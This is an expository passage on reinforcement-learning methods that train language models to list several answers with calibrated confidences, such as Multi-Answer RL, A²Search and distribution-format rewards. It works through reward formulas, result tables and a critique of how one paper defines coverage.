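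### Training a model to write three answers

Besides using calibration to choose how much of a list to keep, developers can train the model to change what it lists. Many reasoning models are trained by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many replies to each question, a program gives each reply a reward, and training makes the replies with higher rewards more likely. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the model learns to give its most likely answer, and mentioning the second most likely does not increase its reward.

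Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, changed the reward. Their method, Multi-Answer RL, has the model reason once and then write K different answers. The reward is the number of correct ones:

reward = Σ 1[aᵢ is correct],

where aᵢ is the i-th answer and 1[ ] equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. Repeating an answer reduces the whole reward to zero. In the earlier exam question, with probabilities of 0.55, 0.25, 0.12 and 0.08, a model that has to give three answers earns the most by naming A, B and C. Its expected reward is 0.92.

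A second version also asks for a confidence qᵢ in each answer and subtracts the average squared error:

reward = Σ 1[aᵢ is correct] − (1/K) Σ (qᵢ − 1[aᵢ is correct])².

This penalty encourages accurate confidences. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the expected squared error is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest when q = p. For A, B and C, the accurate confidences of 55%, 25% and 12% give an average expected penalty of 0.18, while inflated ones of 90%, 70% and 50% give 0.34. Replacing uncertain answers with absurd ones at 0% confidence would avoid the penalty, but the model would lose more from the drop in expected correct answers.

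Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to give three answers. In one experiment, they trained it on 25,000 cases from DDXPlus, a collection of patient descriptions, each with a list of plausible diagnoses. The table gives the results without the confidence penalty.

| Model and request | Correct-answer score | Accuracy of one answer | Tokens per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, asked for three answers | 0.31 | 24% | 1,131 |
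| Trained on single answers, sampled three times | 0.62 | 50% | 1,191 |
| Trained on single answers, asked for three | 0.67 | 42% | 695 |
| Trained on sets of three | 0.79 | 42% | 677 |

Most of the gain over the untrained model comes from ordinary training on single answers, which raises the score from 0.31 to 0.67 when the model is then asked for three. The set reward accounts for the further rise to 0.79. Writing three answers in one reply also uses about 43% fewer tokens than sampling three replies, because the model reasons only once. However, the first answer from the model trained with the set reward is correct 42% of the time, compared with 50% for a single answer from the model trained on single answers.

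### Why the score is not coverage

Puri and colleagues use the name "coverage" for a score that counts correct answers. They describe it as the average number of correct answers per set, but their formula divides that number by the size of the set. The formula can't give a score above 1, yet the trained model scores 1.35 on a programming test.

The diagnosis score of 0.79 is probably also a count. If it were a share, 79% of the listed diagnoses would be correct. The first is correct only 42% of the time, so the second and third would have to be correct almost always. However, the scores in an appendix make more sense as shares, because they fall from 0.78 to 0.62 as the sets grow from two answers to five, while the main text says that the number of correct answers rises.

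If 0.79 is a count, true coverage is between 42% and 79%. It is at least 42% because the first answer alone is correct that often, and at most 79% because each set that contains a correct answer adds at least 1 to the count. The paper doesn't narrow this range.

The result is clearer on questions with missing information. Puri and colleagues took questions that require facts from two passages and removed one or both. Each question has one correct answer, so the number of correct answers per set equals coverage. The trained model's three answers included the correct one on 27% of questions, compared with 20% for the untrained model and 23% for the model trained on single answers.

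### Confidences that add up to one

The squared-error penalty worked well on diagnosis. Puri and colleagues used each set's confidences to calculate the chance that it contained at least one correct answer. For diagnosis, they treated the answers as independent, so confidences of 45%, 35% and 20% give 1 − 0.55 × 0.65 × 0.80, or 71%. They then measured the average gap between these chances and the share of sets that actually contained a correct answer.

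| Test | Gap without the penalty | Gap with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Programming | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Questions with missing information | 0.47 | 0.44 |

The penalty barely helped on the questions with missing information because the model tended to give confidences that added up to 100%. This would be right only if one of the three answers were certain to be correct. For sets with 27% coverage, the confidences should add up to about 27% on average. The format rules reject only totals above 100%, but the model did not learn to give lower ones. Puri and colleagues think that it rarely produced lower totals during training, so it had little chance to learn that they received higher rewards.

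Every set has three answers, and the model can't raise its score by leaving out wrong ones, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model can judge how many answers to list. A user could drop answers with low confidence, but the result would be a thresholded set rather than the one the model reported.

### Training sets of varying size

In *A²Search*, Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025) let the number of answers vary. They trained small Qwen2.5 models that search Wikipedia before answering. Many questions in existing collections have several defensible answers but only one in the answer key. To find the others, Zhang and colleagues collected 80 replies to each of about 50,000 questions from five search models. Four stronger models then checked whether the evidence supported each new answer, and the team kept those that at least three accepted. This added answers to 19% of the questions. Human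 judges agreed with 96 of a sample of 100 accepted answers.

The reward balances missing answers against wrong ones through the F1 score, which is

F1 = 2 × (correct answers listed) / (answers listed + correct answers in the key).

A reply in the proper format gets a reward of 0.1 if it contains no correct answer. If it contains at least one, the reward is 1 − α(1 − F1), where α controls how much an imperfect list reduces the reward. Zhang and colleagues set α to 0.4.

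This reward implicitly penalizes each extra option, as c does in the scoring rules. The next table gives the expected rewards for the four-option example, in which only one answer is correct.

| Set | Expected reward, α = 0.4 | Expected reward, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| A, B | 0.71 | **0.61** |
| A, B, C | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| A, B, C, D | **0.76** | 0.52 |

At α = 0.4, the best reply lists all four options, so this setting favours long lists when the model is unsure. At 0.8, the best reply lists A and B. Zhang and colleagues likewise note that a large α strongly discourages a model from giving many answers. The choice of α therefore matters as much as the wording of a prompt, but users can't change it after training.

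The trained 7-billion-parameter model gave short lists, averaging 1.51 answers per question, and gave a single answer to 75% of questions. On four collections of questions that require several searches, where the answer key has one answer per question, its lists contained that answer 51.2% of the time. A model trained on the same questions with only the original answers was right 44.4% of the time with one answer, and at least one of its three separate replies was correct 49.8% of the time. The lists therefore included the correct answer slightly more often than three samples did, though they averaged only 1.3 to 2.3 answers, depending on the collection.

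The model still gave too few answers. On AmbigQA, a collection of ambiguous questions with an average of 2.1 valid answers each, it gave an average of 1.45. Its lists included about 43% of the valid answers, compared with 38% for single replies from the model trained on the original answers. These percentages count only exact matches with the answer key, so they exclude some correct answers that are worded differently.

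A²Search aims to find several valid answers, each supported by evidence, but it rewards several candidates for a single answer in the same way. It also has no target level, so a user can't ask the model for 90% coverage.

### Training a model to distribute its confidence

Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, tested and trained models on writing a full probability distribution, with a "None of the above" entry for open questions. The table compares this format with two others on open questions, showing the average gap between confidence in the top answer and accuracy, in percentage points.

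| Model | One answer with a confidence | Two guesses with confidences | Full distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 28 | 19 | 10 |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 63 | 57 | 33 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 25 | 15 | 9 |

Removing the "None of the above" entry raised the gap for the prompted Qwen3-4B from 33 to 50 points. The same entry might help with the problem that Puri and colleagues found, because a model's numbers could still add up to one, as they tend to, without implying that one of the named answers must be correct.

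On a collection of general questions, the models tended to name more alternatives and put more probability on "None of the above" when they were less confident in their top answer. After training, this pattern became more regular, and the lists contained the correct answer more often than before at most confidence levels.

That last improvement is a side effect, because the reward depends on whether the top answer is correct and how accurate its confidence is, with a fixed penalty if the confidences don't add up to 1. A reply of "A 60%, B 40%" gets the same reward as "A 60%, None of the above 40%", even when B is correct. A reward for complete lists would have to give credit for B, as Multi-Answer RL does.

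Asking for alternatives can also interfere with reasoning. On olympiad mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B was right 73.4% of the time when it gave one answer with a confidence, but only 67.0% when it had to write a distribution. Wang and colleagues explain that a step in a calculation is usually right or wrong, which leaves few plausible alternatives to list. Training raised accuracy with distributions to 74.0%.

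In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to report how much its own answers vary. They sampled several answers to each question, measured how far the answers differed in meaning, and used labelled examples to convert this measure into a probability of error. The model received a higher reward the closer its stated uncertainty was to that probability. On factual questions, the average gap between stated and actual error rates fell from 42 to 7 percentage points. On school mathematics problems, which were not used in training, it fell from 32 to 3 points.

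This training is relevant to faithfulness because the model learned to predict the spread of its samples without drawing any. Across questions, the rank correlation between its stated uncertainty and the sample-based measure rose from 0.03 to 0.67. The model reports only one number, though. A similar reward could compare a written list with the sampled answers, but Jenane and colleagues did not try this.

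### Calibrating a trained model

A user can combine training and calibration, but calibration has to come after training and use examples that were not in the training data. The model may have seen the answers to its training examples, and would then rank them higher than it ranks the answers to new questions.

Calibration also can't add answers that the model still leaves out of its list after training. To reach 90% coverage on Puri and colleagues' questions with missing information, a user would need longer lists, a better model or the missing passages.
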